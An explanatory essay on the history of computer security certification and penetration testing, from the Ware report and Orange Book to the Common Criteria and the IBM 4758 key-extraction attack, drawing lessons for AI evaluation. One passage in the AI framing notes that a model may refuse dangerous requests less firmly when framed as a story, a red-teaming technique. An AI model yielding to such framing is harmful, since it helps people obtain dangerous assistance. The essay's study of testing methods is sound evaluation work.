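# Compliance testing and penetration testing in computer security, and what their record suggests for AI evaluation

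## Two ways of testing security and where they came from

Computer security testing means finding out whether an attacker could get a system to do something its owner has forbidden, such as handing over another customer's records. Governments and companies have done this systematically since around 1970, mostly by two methods. One is to write down what a secure product must do, have a laboratory check the product against the list, and issue a certificate if it passes. The other is to ask skilled people to break in by whatever route they can find.

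AI developers and the governments that want to supervise them would like to know that a model will not work around its users' instructions or help someone build a weapon. They also test partly with fixed sets of tasks and partly by letting people attack the model. Computer security testers have used both methods for about half a century longer, so there is a long record of what each method caught and missed.

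### What testers look for

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone can use to break a system's security, for instance a program that accepts more input than it has room to store, or a router that still has its factory password. A security requirement is a written statement of what a system must do, or must prevent, to count as secure. A product can meet every requirement on its list and still have vulnerabilities that the list's writers didn't think of.

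The owner wants assurance from either kind of test, meaning grounded confidence that the system will not fail in a specified way. Ross Anderson (2020), in *Assurance and Sustainability*, a chapter of his textbook on security engineering, treats assurance as an estimate of likelihood. He bases the estimate on much besides tests, including who built the system and how, the history of breaches and insurance claims, and how long the vendor will go on issuing patches. Nobody can have assurance that a system is secure in general, only that it will not fail in a particular way, such as by letting a stranger without a password read the payroll file.

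A conformance test checks whether a product meets its written requirements. Suppose a shop has four requirements for its website's login page. Passwords must have at least twelve characters and travel over an encrypted connection. The page must lock an account for an hour after five wrong guesses, and it must show the same error message whether the user name or the password was wrong. A tester checks each requirement in turn. She tries to register with an eleven-character password, and the page rejects it. She types five wrong passwords and then the right one, and the account stays locked. Any competent tester would get the same four results.

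Now the shop pays a tester to break in. He reads the list, concludes that the password box is probably well defended, and instead tries the link for customers who have forgotten their password. The link sends a six-digit code to the customer's phone. He types a few wrong codes and notices that this page never locks. Each code stays valid for a day, and a short program that tries a hundred codes a second can get through all million possibilities in under three hours. He runs the program, sets a new password and logs in as the customer, although the shop still meets all four requirements. His method is called adversarial search, open-ended testing in which skilled people or programs try to make a system fail and choose their next step from what they find. A penetration test is an attempt of this kind that a company authorises, within an agreed scope and time.

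The shop will presumably add a fifth requirement, a limit on guesses at the reset code. A conformance test will then catch that flaw with little effort in every login page checked against the list, but it won't catch the next flaw of a kind nobody has written down.

Weissman (1995), in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*, distinguishes functional tests from penetration tests by what the tester works from. Functional tests confirm that the security features in the specification behave correctly. Penetration tests look for capabilities that are not in any specification and that developers often don't know about. Because flaws aren't specified, penetration testers have to hypothesize them and derive tests from those hypotheses. Weissman adds that most of these tests are thought experiments on paper, and only some go on to a live attack.

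### Confirmatory and exploratory tests

Conformance tests are one kind of fixed protocol, in which the tester decides on the claim, the method and the pass criterion before running the test. Scientists would call such a test confirmatory. In a preregistered drug trial, for example, investigators record which outcome they will measure before the trial starts, so that they can't later choose whichever outcome came out well. In exploratory work, investigators don't fix these things in advance, and they follow up whatever looks odd.

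A fixed protocol lets two laboratories compare products and repeat each other's work, but the result applies only to the claim they chose to test, and a vendor who knows the protocol can build a product to pass it. An exploratory test can uncover almost any kind of flaw. However, two testers given the same product will often find different flaws, and the number they report depends on their skill and patience as well as on the product.

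AI evaluations divide into roughly the same two categories. Benchmark suites with thresholds are confirmatory. For example, a developer might assemble a few hundred hacking tasks, decide how to present and score them, and commit in advance to stricter safeguards for any model that solves more than a given share. Without a threshold, a benchmark is just a measurement, with no claim to confirm. AI red teaming is exploratory. It applies adversarial search to an AI model or a product built on one. A red teamer might notice that a model refuses a dangerous request less firmly when it is part of a story, and then focus on testing other stories.

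Red teaming can easily turn into a fixed protocol. Red teamers only have to save the prompts that worked, run the same set against every new model and set a pass mark, much as the shop did when it added its fifth requirement.

### The Ware report

During the 1960s computers began to serve many users at once from separate terminals, so a person cleared for secret files and a person with no clearance might have programs running in the same memory. In 1967 the US Department of Defense assembled a task force on the problem under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), is usually called the Ware report. The task force thought that existing technology could protect a system whose users all had clearances and sat at guarded terminals, but not one open to uncleared users.

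Before a computer handled classified information, the task force wanted someone to certify it, and it distinguished three kinds of certification:

- Design certification establishes that the safeguards built into the hardware and software work as intended and together amount to acceptable protection.
- Installation certification establishes that those safeguards are present and running at a particular site, and that the site's staff and procedures support them.
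- Recertification repeats some of this work at intervals, and also after a malfunction, maintenance or a modification.

Later schemes mainly certified designs. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) classes the two best-known, the Orange Book and the Common Criteria, as design certification. Evaluators under such schemes can vouch for a security property of a product, but without something like installation certification, it is hard to say that the property holds in the bank or ministry that bought the product.

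The task force's procedure for certifying a design called for certifiers to list every component with a security function, work out how each could fail and with what probability, and combine these into an estimate of the chance that classified information would leak. In the same pages, the task force conceded that identifying every way a system might fail is almost impossible, so it is hard to see how anyone could have trusted the estimate.

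The scheme also included attacks. For sensitive systems, the task force wanted some "deliberate diagnostic attempts at penetration" to be unannounced, and it wanted an external group to do some of the testing. It also wanted each machine to run a program that would keep trying to violate the security controls with no more privileges than an ordinary user. If the program ever succeeded, the system was to withhold all information from its users until someone had assessed the situation. Both methods were therefore present from the start, and the emphasis on each has varied since.

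### Tiger teams and the Anderson report

James P. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force on behalf of a panel of specialists, described the work of "tiger teams", groups that tried to break into computer systems with permission. These teams had attacked standard commercial systems and systems modified to make them secure, and the panel knew of no team that had yet failed. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) added that attackers had also broken into systems that were said to be secure because all their known bugs had been fixed. Fixing the known bugs was not enough because, as Weissman later pointed out, an attacker needs only one flaw, so the vendor has to fix them all.

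This run of success left the panel wary of tiger teams. Anderson objected that the results depended heavily on who was on the team, and that fixing what a team found gave no assurance that it had found everything. If a team failed to break in, he wrote, the system's security was simply unknown. That seems too strong, since a very good team's failure is presumably some evidence of security, but he was right that nobody had a way to say how much. He also thought the Ware report's list of criteria was necessary but not sufficient, and that publishing it might have done harm for that reason.

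The panel proposed testing one small component instead of a whole operating system. One system it discussed, Honeywell's GCOS III, had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, including its supporting software. Most of it ran with the memory checks switched off, so a mistake almost anywhere might give an attacker control of the whole machine. The panel wanted to gather the security decisions into a single component that would implement what it called a reference monitor. Whenever a program tried to access a file, a device or another program, this component would check the attempt against a list of what the user was allowed to do. It had to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough for analysts to examine and test completely.

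The last condition is the one that matters for testing, because analysts who have examined all of a small component and found nothing wrong have learned something that a tiger team cannot learn from a few weeks with 300,000 instructions. The argument assumes, as Anderson stated, that the hardware works, that the system has correctly identified its users, and that guards and locks protect the building.

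### The Orange Book

In 1983 the Department of Defense turned these ideas into a grading scheme, the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, which it revised two years later (Department of Defense, 1985). It was commonly called the Orange Book, after its cover. It sorted operating systems into divisions from D, for products that failed to earn a higher grade, up to A, and split the middle divisions into classes.

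C1, the lowest passing class, required the system to make users identify themselves before doing anything else it controlled, to check their identity with a protected mechanism such as a password, and to keep the password data from unauthorised users. These requirements suit a conformance test, but C1 testers also had to make sure that there was no obvious way to bypass the protection. From B1 upwards, a team that understood the implementation had to study the design documents and code to try to uncover every flaw that would let an outsider read or change protected data. For B2, the evaluators had to find the security-critical part of the system "relatively resistant to penetration", and for B3 that part also had to be small enough to analyse fully, as Anderson had required. Weissman accordingly lists penetration testing as compulsory for B2, B3 and A1.

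In the Department's guidelines on testing, the evaluation team reran the developer's own tests and then designed new ones, aimed at getting round the security mechanisms of that particular system. The minimum effort rose with the division:

| Division | Tests of the team's own | Duration of testing | Minimum hands-on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | at least 5 | 1 to 3 months | 20 hours |
| B | at least 15 | 2 to 4 months | 30 hours per member |
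| A | at least 25 | 3 to 6 months | 50 hours per member |

Twenty-five attempts is not many against a large operating system. The rule is interesting mainly because the Department set how much effort the testers had to make but let them choose what to try.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, carried out the evaluations at taxpayers' expense. Cryptosmith's *Computer Security Product Evaluations* dates the first completed evaluation to 1984. Since the government was also the main customer, the NSA had good reason to want accurate results, but less reason to hurry. According to Ross Anderson, an evaluation could take two or three years, so the products on the approved list were always out of date and few people outside government wanted them.

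### ITSEC and the Common Criteria

European governments wrote their own shared scheme, the *Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria* (1991), or ITSEC. It divided assurance into correctness and effectiveness. Correctness concerned whether the developers had built the security functions properly. Effectiveness concerned whether those functions suited the threats, worked together and withstood direct attack, and whether the construction had left exploitable weaknesses. Both of the older methods fit within this division.

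The change with the longest-lasting consequences was that, under ITSEC, the vendor arranged the evaluation and paid a licensed private laboratory to do it. Ross Anderson calls this a pernicious innovation because vendors shopped around for whichever laboratory would ask the fewest questions or charge the least. A laboratory that cut corners could in theory lose its licence, but Anderson says none ever did.

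When military budgets fell after the Cold War, the United States and its allies agreed to replace the Orange Book and ITSEC with a single scheme, the Common Criteria, and did most of the work on it in 1994 and 1995. The new scheme followed the European model. Vendors pay commercial laboratories for all but the highest levels of evaluation, and each class of product can have its own requirements, whereas the Orange Book based all its requirements on protecting military secrets. Evaluators still check claims and look for ways to attack the product, and how hard they look depends largely on the level of evaluation the vendor requested.

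## How a Common Criteria evaluation works and what it catches

A company makes a branch-office router that also lets staff connect to the office network from home. The company wants to sell it to a US agency that handles classified information. The agency has no practical way to audit the router's internals, so it relies on a Common Criteria certificate, which US policy requires for national security systems.

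Patel (2026), in *SoK*, reports that an evaluation costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes months to years. Patel tested network and server products at a commercial laboratory in the United States between 2019 and 2021, and describes the work from the evaluator's side. The paper is one person's view of one national scheme, and client confidentiality keeps many of its examples general. But it is a useful guide to what happens during an evaluation, because earlier researchers mostly studied the inputs and outputs.

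### What the vendor claims

The company first decides which parts of the router the laboratory will examine. These parts are the target of evaluation, and everything else belongs to its operational environment. The company then writes a security target, a document stating the claims the laboratory will evaluate the router against. According to Ross Anderson's *Assurance and Sustainability*, the writer usually lists threats, assumptions and security objectives, often from standard catalogues, and makes tables showing which objectives answer which threats. One catalogue assumption is that people manage their roles on the product securely, which Anderson paraphrases as developers and operators behaving themselves.

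Vendors often start from a protection profile, a set of security requirements for one class of product. There are profiles for network devices, smartcards, voting machines and the transponders that record when someone last emptied a waste bin. The vendor then adapts the profile to a single product in a document called the security target.

The laboratory examines nothing outside the security target, so it matters a great deal where the company draws the boundary. If the boundary is too wide, the company will owe the laboratory design documents for components it didn't write, such as a bundled software library, and the evaluation will stall. The certificate will leave out features that customers rely on if the boundary is too narrow. The company can also assign security functions to the environment. For instance, it might state that the customer's staff directory checks passwords, which makes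 password checking an assumption that nobody tests. Patel accepts that each delegation may be reasonable, but thinks enough of them can leave an evaluation with little substance.

Some vendors have to redraw the boundary of the target of evaluation (TOE) partway through. The revision history of one published security target includes the entry "Expanded the TOE boundary to address certifier ORs". ORs are observation reports, in which evaluators raise problems. Another vendor removed requirements in one revision and added components in a later one.

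### Graded levels and exact conformance

Outside the United States, the company would also choose how thoroughly it wanted the laboratory to check its claims. The Common Criteria offer seven evaluation assurance levels, or EALs. DIN, the German standards institute, lists their official names, which run from "functionally tested" at EAL1 to "formally verified design and tested" at EAL7. At EAL7, the vendor has to describe parts of the design in mathematical notation and prove things about them. A higher level means that the laboratory has checked the vendor's claimed security features more thoroughly, not that the product has more of them.

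EAL4 is the highest level that commercial products commonly reach. In 2020, by Anderson's count, 85 of 1,472 certified products had EAL6 or above. Vendors can also add single requirements from a higher level, which they mark with a plus sign. In June 2024 the official list, Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, included several data diodes (devices that let data flow in only one direction) at EAL4+ with the most demanding grade of vulnerability analysis.

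The US scheme, run by the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), has replaced EALs with exact conformance. The security target must contain exactly the requirements in a protection profile, and where the profile offers a choice, the vendor may pick only from the listed options. Every product in the class must meet the same requirements and pass the same tests.

A buyer can therefore compare two routers with US certificates more or less directly. Two firewalls at EAL4 are harder to compare, because their vendors may have claimed different things, and because under the graded system each vendor writes its own test plan and the laboratory measures coverage against that vendor's specification. But exact conformance also means that a vendor whose router will protect something unusually valuable can't ask the US scheme to examine it more thoroughly and certify that it has done so.

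Some vendors get both kinds of certificate. The 2024 list has two Canadian entries for Fortinet firewalls running version 6.2.7 of the company's operating system, one at EAL4+ and one for compliance with a protection profile.

Anderson has a low opinion of the shared profiles that vendors, governments and academics began writing together in 2015. He thinks vendors have captured the system outside Europe, citing the certified fax machine, which behaves as a fax machine should but doesn't encrypt faxes. This seems to be a complaint about what the profiles require, since a committee could write a strict profile and have laboratories test products for exact conformance to it.

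### In the laboratory

The evaluator unpacks the router and follows the vendor's instructions until the router is in the evaluated configuration, the exact settings in which the claims have to hold. This step already exposes problems. Patel describes manuals that leave out steps or use old names for menus the vendor had renamed two versions earlier. Sometimes an evaluator who made a mistake could recover only by doing a factory reset, even with the security target to hand. A device may also lose a setting when it restarts, so evaluators change the setting, reboot and check it again.

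The evaluator then carries out the prescribed tests. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) contains the rules for evaluators. It divides the job into small "work units" and defines the verbs used in them. "Check" means to make a simple comparison, which takes no expertise, while "examine" means to analyse something using expertise. NIAP's profiles go further and set out the steps the evaluator must carry out for each requirement.

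Patel, for example, describes a device whose security target lists twelve cipher suites, which are named combinations of algorithms that two computers agree to use when they open an encrypted connection. The evaluator offers the device one suite at a time and finds that it accepts only nine. In another case, the vendor says that its device refuses outdated versions of a protocol, but the device accepts one.

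The third case concerns digital certificates, the signed files that computers use to prove their identity to each other. A device is supposed to follow a chain of signatures back to an authority it trusts. The evaluator invalidates a certificate in the middle of the chain, and the device accepts the chain anyway.

These failures differ a lot in importance. An attacker who exploited the broken chain might be able to impersonate a server that the router trusts. But a router with nine good cipher suites may be just as safe as one with twelve, and the vendor can fix the mismatch by amending the security target to claim nine, which makes the document accurate without making the router any safer. If the profile requires a feature that the product lacks, amending the document won't help, and the evaluation waits for new firmware or the vendor gives up.

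Patel thinks vendors rarely make false claims on purpose. They copy an old security target forward, or write from a specification sheet instead of from the software they send to the laboratory. Sometimes the feature exists, but following the vendor's own instructions for securing the device switches it off. The examples of cipher suites and broken chains describe laboratory practice in general, without naming products or giving rates. They are good evidence of the kinds of flaw that conformance tests catch before certification, but not of how often laboratories catch them.

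Evaluators can also test some requirements more thoroughly than others. When the router acts as a server, the evaluator can connect to it from a machine full of test tools and vary one thing at a time. When it acts as a client, the router has to start the connection itself, and it may give the evaluator little control over how. Patel sometimes had to copy the tools onto the device and run them there. Other requirements concern failures that nobody can cause from outside, such as a breakdown in the random number generator, so the evaluator may have to test a build that the vendor has modified for the purpose. Evaluators also test requirements separately, so they can miss a flaw that appears only when two features interact.

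A device's correct refusal is harder to document than an acceptance. If the evaluator types a wrong password over an encrypted connection, the recording shows encrypted traffic and then a disconnection. It doesn't show whether the wrong password caused the refusal, so the evidence depends partly on the evaluator's notes.

### Cryptography and FIPS 140

The United States has a separate scheme for cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data and hold the keys. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched it in 1994, and independent laboratories test modules against a standard called FIPS 140. The standard has four levels, and Anderson complains about the gap between the top two. A vendor can reach level 3 by setting the circuit in epoxy resin, but only a few devices have reached level 4. Many vendors therefore aim for what they call "level 3.5". FIPS 140 has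 no such grade, so they often use a Common Criteria certificate to show customers abroad that a device exceeds level 3. Anderson also objects that the scheme covers a device's hardware but not the applications that run on it.

NIST also has a validation programme for individual algorithms, and both schemes use it. If our company claims an algorithm that the programme covers, NIAP requires a NIST certificate for it. Algorithm tests are pure conformance tests, because for most operations the standard allows only one correct output for a given key and message, and the laboratory can check whether the device produces it.

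Most of the problems Patel reports at this stage are mismatches. The vendor has a certificate for its software library, but the certificate doesn't cover the key size the vendor claims, or the vendor earned it on a different processor or has patched the library since. Each of these apparent paperwork problems stops the evaluation, because the Common Criteria laboratory can't substitute its own tests for a missing validation.

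A router can compute every algorithm correctly and still be insecure if an attacker can guess its keys. The network device profile therefore also requires an assessment of the router's source of randomness and how unpredictable its raw output is. This is often difficult because the source may be inside a chip from another manufacturer that won't document it. The analysis may also need more raw data than the router can store, so evaluators write scripts to move the data off the device in pieces. It is also hard to prove that a router has destroyed an old key, because flash memory spreads its writes around to reduce wear and a copy may survive after the software has overwritten the key.

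### The search for vulnerabilities

Up to this point the evaluator has mostly followed a script. The Common Criteria also require a limited form of adversarial search, through a family of vulnerability analysis requirements called AVA_VAN. The family has five grades. At each grade, the evaluator looks for possible weaknesses, works out whether an attacker of a given strength could exploit them, and checks this with penetration tests. The grades differ in how the evaluator searches and how strong an attacker the product must resist. The table lists CCMB's rules for each grade and the EALs that include it.

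| Grade | Included in | How the evaluator looks for weaknesses | Attacker to resist | Fails if a working attack scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | EAL1 | Searches public sources | Basic | 9 or less |
| AVA_VAN.2 | EAL2, EAL3 | Also draws on experience of similar products | Basic | 9 or less |
| AVA_VAN.3 | EAL4 | Follows up worries about the design documents | Enhanced-Basic | 13 or less |
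| AVA_VAN.4 | EAL5 | Works through the evidence by a stated plan | Moderate | 19 or less |
| AVA_VAN.5 | EAL6, EAL7 | Works through the evidence by a stated plan | High | 24 or less |

At the third grade, the evaluator might notice that one interface is needlessly complicated and look there for mistakes. She may not be able to describe her steps before she starts, because each one depends on what she has found, and the methodology allows for this. At the two highest grades, she has to say in advance what evidence she will study and how. She might, for instance, plan to go through every interface specification and ask what malformed input could do. Although she still has to think of the attacks herself, these grades move partway back towards a fixed protocol, presumably because a plan makes it harder to overlook a whole area.

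Evaluations under NIAP's profiles require much less than this. Patel says the evaluator searches public sources for known vulnerabilities that might apply to the product, then tests whether they do, assuming an attacker with limited time, standard equipment and public information. A buyer who hears that the laboratory did penetration testing will probably imagine skilled people attacking the router for weeks. Patel, who had less hands-on experience with this part of the work, thinks the depth of the testing depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time.

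Even so, the search is good at catching old flaws in third-party software, provided that the vendor lists its components honestly. An evaluator who doesn't know that the router contains an outdated encryption library won't search for that library's known flaws.

### Scoring an attack

The scores in the table's last column measure attack potential, which is the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment an attack needs. A hypothetical attack on the router shows how the scoring works.

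An employee who connects from home sends the router four messages: a greeting, a user name, a password and a request to open the connection. An expert buys one of the routers, downloads its software from the company's website and studies it for three weeks. She discovers that if she sends the greeting and then skips to the fourth message, the router opens the connection without asking for a password. She can now get into any customer's network from her own computer in a few minutes. CCMB classes this kind of attack as bypassing and suggests that evaluators try leaving out a step in an expected sequence. A conformance test that sends a wrong password and checks that the router refuses it would miss this flaw.

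| Factor | Points available | This attack | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two months 7, three 10, four 13, five 15, six 17, longer 19 | Three weeks | 4 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 | Expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 | Public | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | Easy: one router to study, brief access to the target | 1 |
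| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 | Ordinary computer | 0 |
| Total | | | 11 |

With 11 points, the attack requires Enhanced-Basic potential. The router therefore fails AVA_VAN.3 and everything above it, so it can't have an EAL4 certificate, but it still meets AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2. Even if the laboratory had carried out this attack itself, the router could still pass at EAL2, because the flaw would count as a "residual vulnerability" that only an attacker stronger than the one assumed at that level could exploit.

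The result is sensitive to the evaluator's judgement. If the evaluator decided that the attacker needed only to be proficient, the total would fall to 8 and the router would fail at every grade. If the company shared its software only with partners who had signed a confidentiality agreement, the evaluator would add 3 points for restricted knowledge. The total would then be 14, and the router would pass AVA_VAN.3 with the same flaw. If someone published a program that carried out the attack, a layman could use it within a day, and the total would fall to about 1.

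The methodology includes a worked example of a terminal where users log in with a number of at least four digits. Repeated digits and sequences such as 7654 are not allowed, which leaves 5,026 possible four-digit numbers. The terminal locks for an hour after six wrong guesses but resets its count every five minutes, so an attacker can make five guesses every five minutes without locking it. Guessing the number takes 2,513 tries on average, or about 42 hours. This attack scores one point, which the accompanying text rates as below Basic and the methodology's table, where Basic covers 0 to 9, rates as Basic. The mechanism fails under both ratings.

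CCMB concedes that the values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. It also warns that several weaknesses with high scores may be easier to exploit together than any of them alone. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has published separate rules for one kind of hardware. In its *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), the number of samples an attacker needs is a separate factor. The scale is probably best seen as a way to make evaluators set out their reasoning in a common form, and it doesn't measure how likely an attack is.

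### What the certificate says

The evaluator writes up the tests and the evidence in a technical report, which the national scheme reviews. If the reviewers are satisfied, the scheme issues the certificate and publishes the security target and a short certification report, but not the evaluator's technical report.

The certificate states that an accredited laboratory examined a particular version of the router, in a particular configuration, against the requirements in its security target using the common methodology, and that the scheme reviewed the work. It doesn't state that the router is free of vulnerabilities, and it doesn't cover features outside the target of evaluation, other settings or the next software version. If an administrator enables an old cipher suite to support an old laptop, the certificate no longer applies to that router, and the administrator gets no warning of this.

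Each patch the company releases also creates a version that the laboratory hasn't evaluated. In July 2026 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* page carried an alert about a critical vulnerability in a certified Cisco router, with advice to move to a later version. Vendors can extend a certificate to an updated product through a maintenance procedure, but this usually takes longer than releasing the patch.

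More than thirty countries recognise each other's certificates. Under Common Criteria's rules, this recognition covers levels up to EAL2, or up to EAL4 if the product follows an internationally agreed collaborative profile. Other countries treat any higher certificate as EAL2, so a vendor that pays for an EAL5 evaluation in one country may get little official credit elsewhere for the extra work. Certificates stay on the main list for five years and then move to an archive, unless the vendor has had them extended.

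### CC:2022 and the European scheme

The Common Criteria are moving to a new edition, CC:2022, which has five parts and a companion methodology and brings exact conformance into the international standard. According to Common Criteria's *Publications* page, evaluations under the previous edition, version 3.1, generally had to start by 30 June 2024. Vendors may still base a CC:2022 security target on an older protection profile until the end of 2027.

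The change has been difficult. Evaluators must apply the latest corrections along with the standard, and CCMB's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) runs to 263 pages. Many entries fix cross-references, but others rewrite definitions. In a letter to the responsible ISO working group, the Common Criteria Users Forum (CCUF, 2026) complained that the corrections made the new edition hard to use and asked for a revised standard as soon as possible. ISO (2026) published a new edition of the standard's first part in May, and a new edition of the methodology came out the same month.

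Committees have also been slow to rewrite their profiles. Exact-conformance evaluations could start under version 3.1 until the end of 2025, but IPA, the agency that runs Japan's scheme, decided to keep accepting them until six months after each replacement profile appears. Even so, new evaluations are using CC:2022. *Current certifications*, a list from the Swedish laboratory Combitech, includes office printers at EAL2 and a login product at EAL3 under the new edition.

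In the European Union, a common scheme called EUCC is replacing the national ones. The European Commission set it up by regulation in 2024, and it keeps the Common Criteria's requirements and methods. Under the Dutch timetable in TrustCB's *EUCC and CCv3.1 FAQ*, the national scheme was to stop taking applications by 27 February 2025 but could issue certificates for one more year. The EU has since moved to add technical documents to EUCC, partly to help laboratories apply CC:2022 consistently, according to an amendment on EUR-Lex.

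### Why fixed tests are easy to compare, repeat and prepare for

Like other fixed protocols, the cipher suite test gives results that buyers can compare and other laboratories can reproduce. If two laboratories count different numbers of suites on the same software in the same configuration, they can check their recordings to find out why. The search for vulnerabilities is harder to repeat. CCMB argues that a second evaluator can reach the same conclusion in a different way, but that depends on her being about as skilled as the first.

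In practice, the comparison depends on how rigorous the laboratories are. Anderson says that their rigour varies widely between countries, with Germany almost impossibly difficult and Spain and Hungary lenient. These differences should matter more when a laboratory judges whether an attack needs an expert than when it counts cipher suites.

Vendors can also prepare cheaply, because NIAP's profiles and their test steps are public. Patel estimates that one engineer with a spreadsheet can compare a product with a profile, requirement by requirement, in a week. The company can then run the laboratory's tests on its router with ordinary equipment, check the router's components against lists of known vulnerabilities, and ask someone who has never seen the router to set it up from the manual. If it leaves all this to the laboratory, it may have to pay for repeat tests, write new firmware and send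 an amended security target back for review while the customer waits.

Preparing for the test helps in this case. If the company finds in its own testing that the router accepts broken certificate chains, and fixes the flaw, its customers are as well off as if the laboratory had caught it. A count of the flaws that laboratories find would understate what the tests achieve, because vendors who have read the profile may remove many flaws before the evaluation. But the company's engineers will be working from the same list as the laboratory, and that list may give them no reason to try sending the fourth login message straight after the first.

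## What certified products missed, and why

Laboratories find some of a product's flaws before it gets a certificate, and researchers and criminals find others afterwards. Public databases list many of the flaws found later, so we can check how certified products have fared.

### Known vulnerabilities in certified products

*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) compared the whole official list of Common Criteria certificates, 1,631 active and 3,725 archived, with the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public catalogue of flaws in software and hardware. It found at least one known vulnerability in 88 products with active certificates and 274 with archived ones, for a total of 362, or about 7%.

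A program matched certificates to the database, which lists affected products in a standard format with fields for vendor, product and version. The program looked for certificates with the same vendor and main version numbers. It then compared the product names by counting the letters it would have to add or delete to turn one name into the other. Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and judged 89% of those matches correct.

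The true share is probably well above 7%, because the program could link only 684 certificates, about 13%, to any product named in the database. Slightly more than half of those had a known vulnerability, but that figure is presumably too high, since a product is more likely to be listed in the database once someone has reported a flaw in it. The program also counted flaws in parts of a product that the laboratory had never examined, and it couldn't determine whether the vendor had already patched the certified version.

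About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified. A certificate covers one fixed version, so most of these flaws were presumably in the product while the laboratory was testing it. The other 41% were public before certification, and the evaluator's search of public sources should have found them. Some of these may have been patched, outside the target of evaluation or wrongly matched to the product, so the data don't show how many the laboratory missed.

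The flaws were ordinary. Of the 3,114 vulnerabilities, 892 were buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory it has set aside, and 487 came from failing to check input properly. The eight most common kinds of flaw in an earlier study of open-source software were all among the fifteen most common here. Certification doesn't seem to have eliminated any of the usual mistakes, but it may have made them rarer, since two groups of products can have the same mix of flaws and very different numbers of them.

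### Whether higher assurance levels help

Vendors pay more for a higher evaluation assurance level, so products at higher levels should have fewer and less serious flaws. Janovsky and colleagues tested this with a rank correlation, which would be −1 if products at higher levels always had fewer flaws and 0 if the level made no difference. They counted only flaws that became public while the certificate was valid, and measured severity with a standard score from 0 to 10. They also looked separately at some of the requirements that make up an assurance level.

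| What the vendor bought more of | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation assurance level overall | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.33 |
| Independent testing by the laboratory | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Detail in the description of interfaces | −0.06 | −0.24 |
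| Procedures for fixing reported flaws | +0.06 (not significant) | +0.14 (not significant) |

A product's assurance level is almost unrelated to its number of known flaws and modestly related to their severity. The link with severity may not mean that stricter evaluation makes flaws less serious. The analysis pools operating systems, firewalls, printers and many other products, and those that vendors submit for strict evaluation may differ from the rest in other ways. For instance, a flaw gets a lower severity score if the attacker has to be in the same room as the device, so products with few network connections would tend to have low scores regardless of how they were tested.

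The number of known flaws also depends on how many people have looked for them and whether the vendor reports the ones they find. This could explain the last row of the table. Vendors with a procedure for fixing flaws may publish more of their software's defects, rather than write worse software.

The largest gap in the analysis is smartcards, the chips in bank cards, passports and identity cards. Janovsky and colleagues left them out because the industry rarely reports flaws to the database. They could match only 23 smartcard certificates to a vulnerability, and those matches came from two flaws. A follow-up, *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024), found that smartcards account for about a third of all certificates and for 72% of the active ones at EAL4 or above. The test of whether high assurance levels help therefore excludes most of the products certified at those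 levels.

CRoCS (2026), the research group at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic that built the matching tool, still maintains it. By June 2026 the tool's website listed 6,995 records, including certificates under the new European scheme. The group's 2024 study examined how certified products depend on each other and didn't repeat the comparison of assurance levels with flaws.

The correlations have too many confounders to show why evaluators miss things. Individual cases are more useful, because researchers have worked out in detail what went wrong in several of them.

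### The IBM 4758 and software nobody evaluated

Banks keep their most important cryptographic keys in hardware security modules, add-on computer cards that store the keys and restrict how they can be used. IBM's 4758 was the first to reach level 4, the top level of FIPS 140, the US scheme for cryptographic modules. According to Murdoch and colleagues, it protected the keys from physical attack with epoxy resin, several layers of tamper-detecting mesh, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors.

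Bond, one of Murdoch's co-authors, extracted the keys in 2001 without tampering with the hardware. He attacked the Common Cryptographic Architecture, IBM software that ran on the card but hadn't been covered by the evaluation. This software controlled which commands the card carried out, and it was supposed to prevent any employee acting alone from learning the most sensitive keys.

The attack exploits the relationship between an old cipher, DES, and its stronger successor, triple-DES. A DES key has 56 bits, short enough for an attacker to try every possible key. Triple-DES uses a 112-bit key made of two DES keys, left and right. It encrypts with the left key, decrypts with the right key, and encrypts with the left key again. If the two keys are identical, the decryption cancels the first encryption, and the result is plain DES. The designers wanted this so that new equipment could work with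 old.

The 4758 supported both ciphers. It let users export a 112-bit key only if the key was encrypted under another 112-bit key, since anyone could have broken the encryption under a 56-bit one. A dishonest employee could get round the rule in four steps:

1. He asks the card to generate two 56-bit keys. The card doesn't show them to him, but he can find each one by trying all the possibilities, which took about two days in 2001.
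2. He tells the card to make a 112-bit key with one of these as its left half and the other as its right half. The software should have refused, but it didn't check that the two halves belonged together.
3. He asks the card to export its other 112-bit keys, encrypted under the key he has just made. The two halves are different, so the card treats it as a full-strength key and complies.
4. He decrypts the exported keys on his own computer.

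Guessing a 112-bit key could take 2<sup>112</sup> attempts, while guessing two 56-bit keys one after the other takes at most 2<sup>57</sup>, about 36 quadrillion times fewer.

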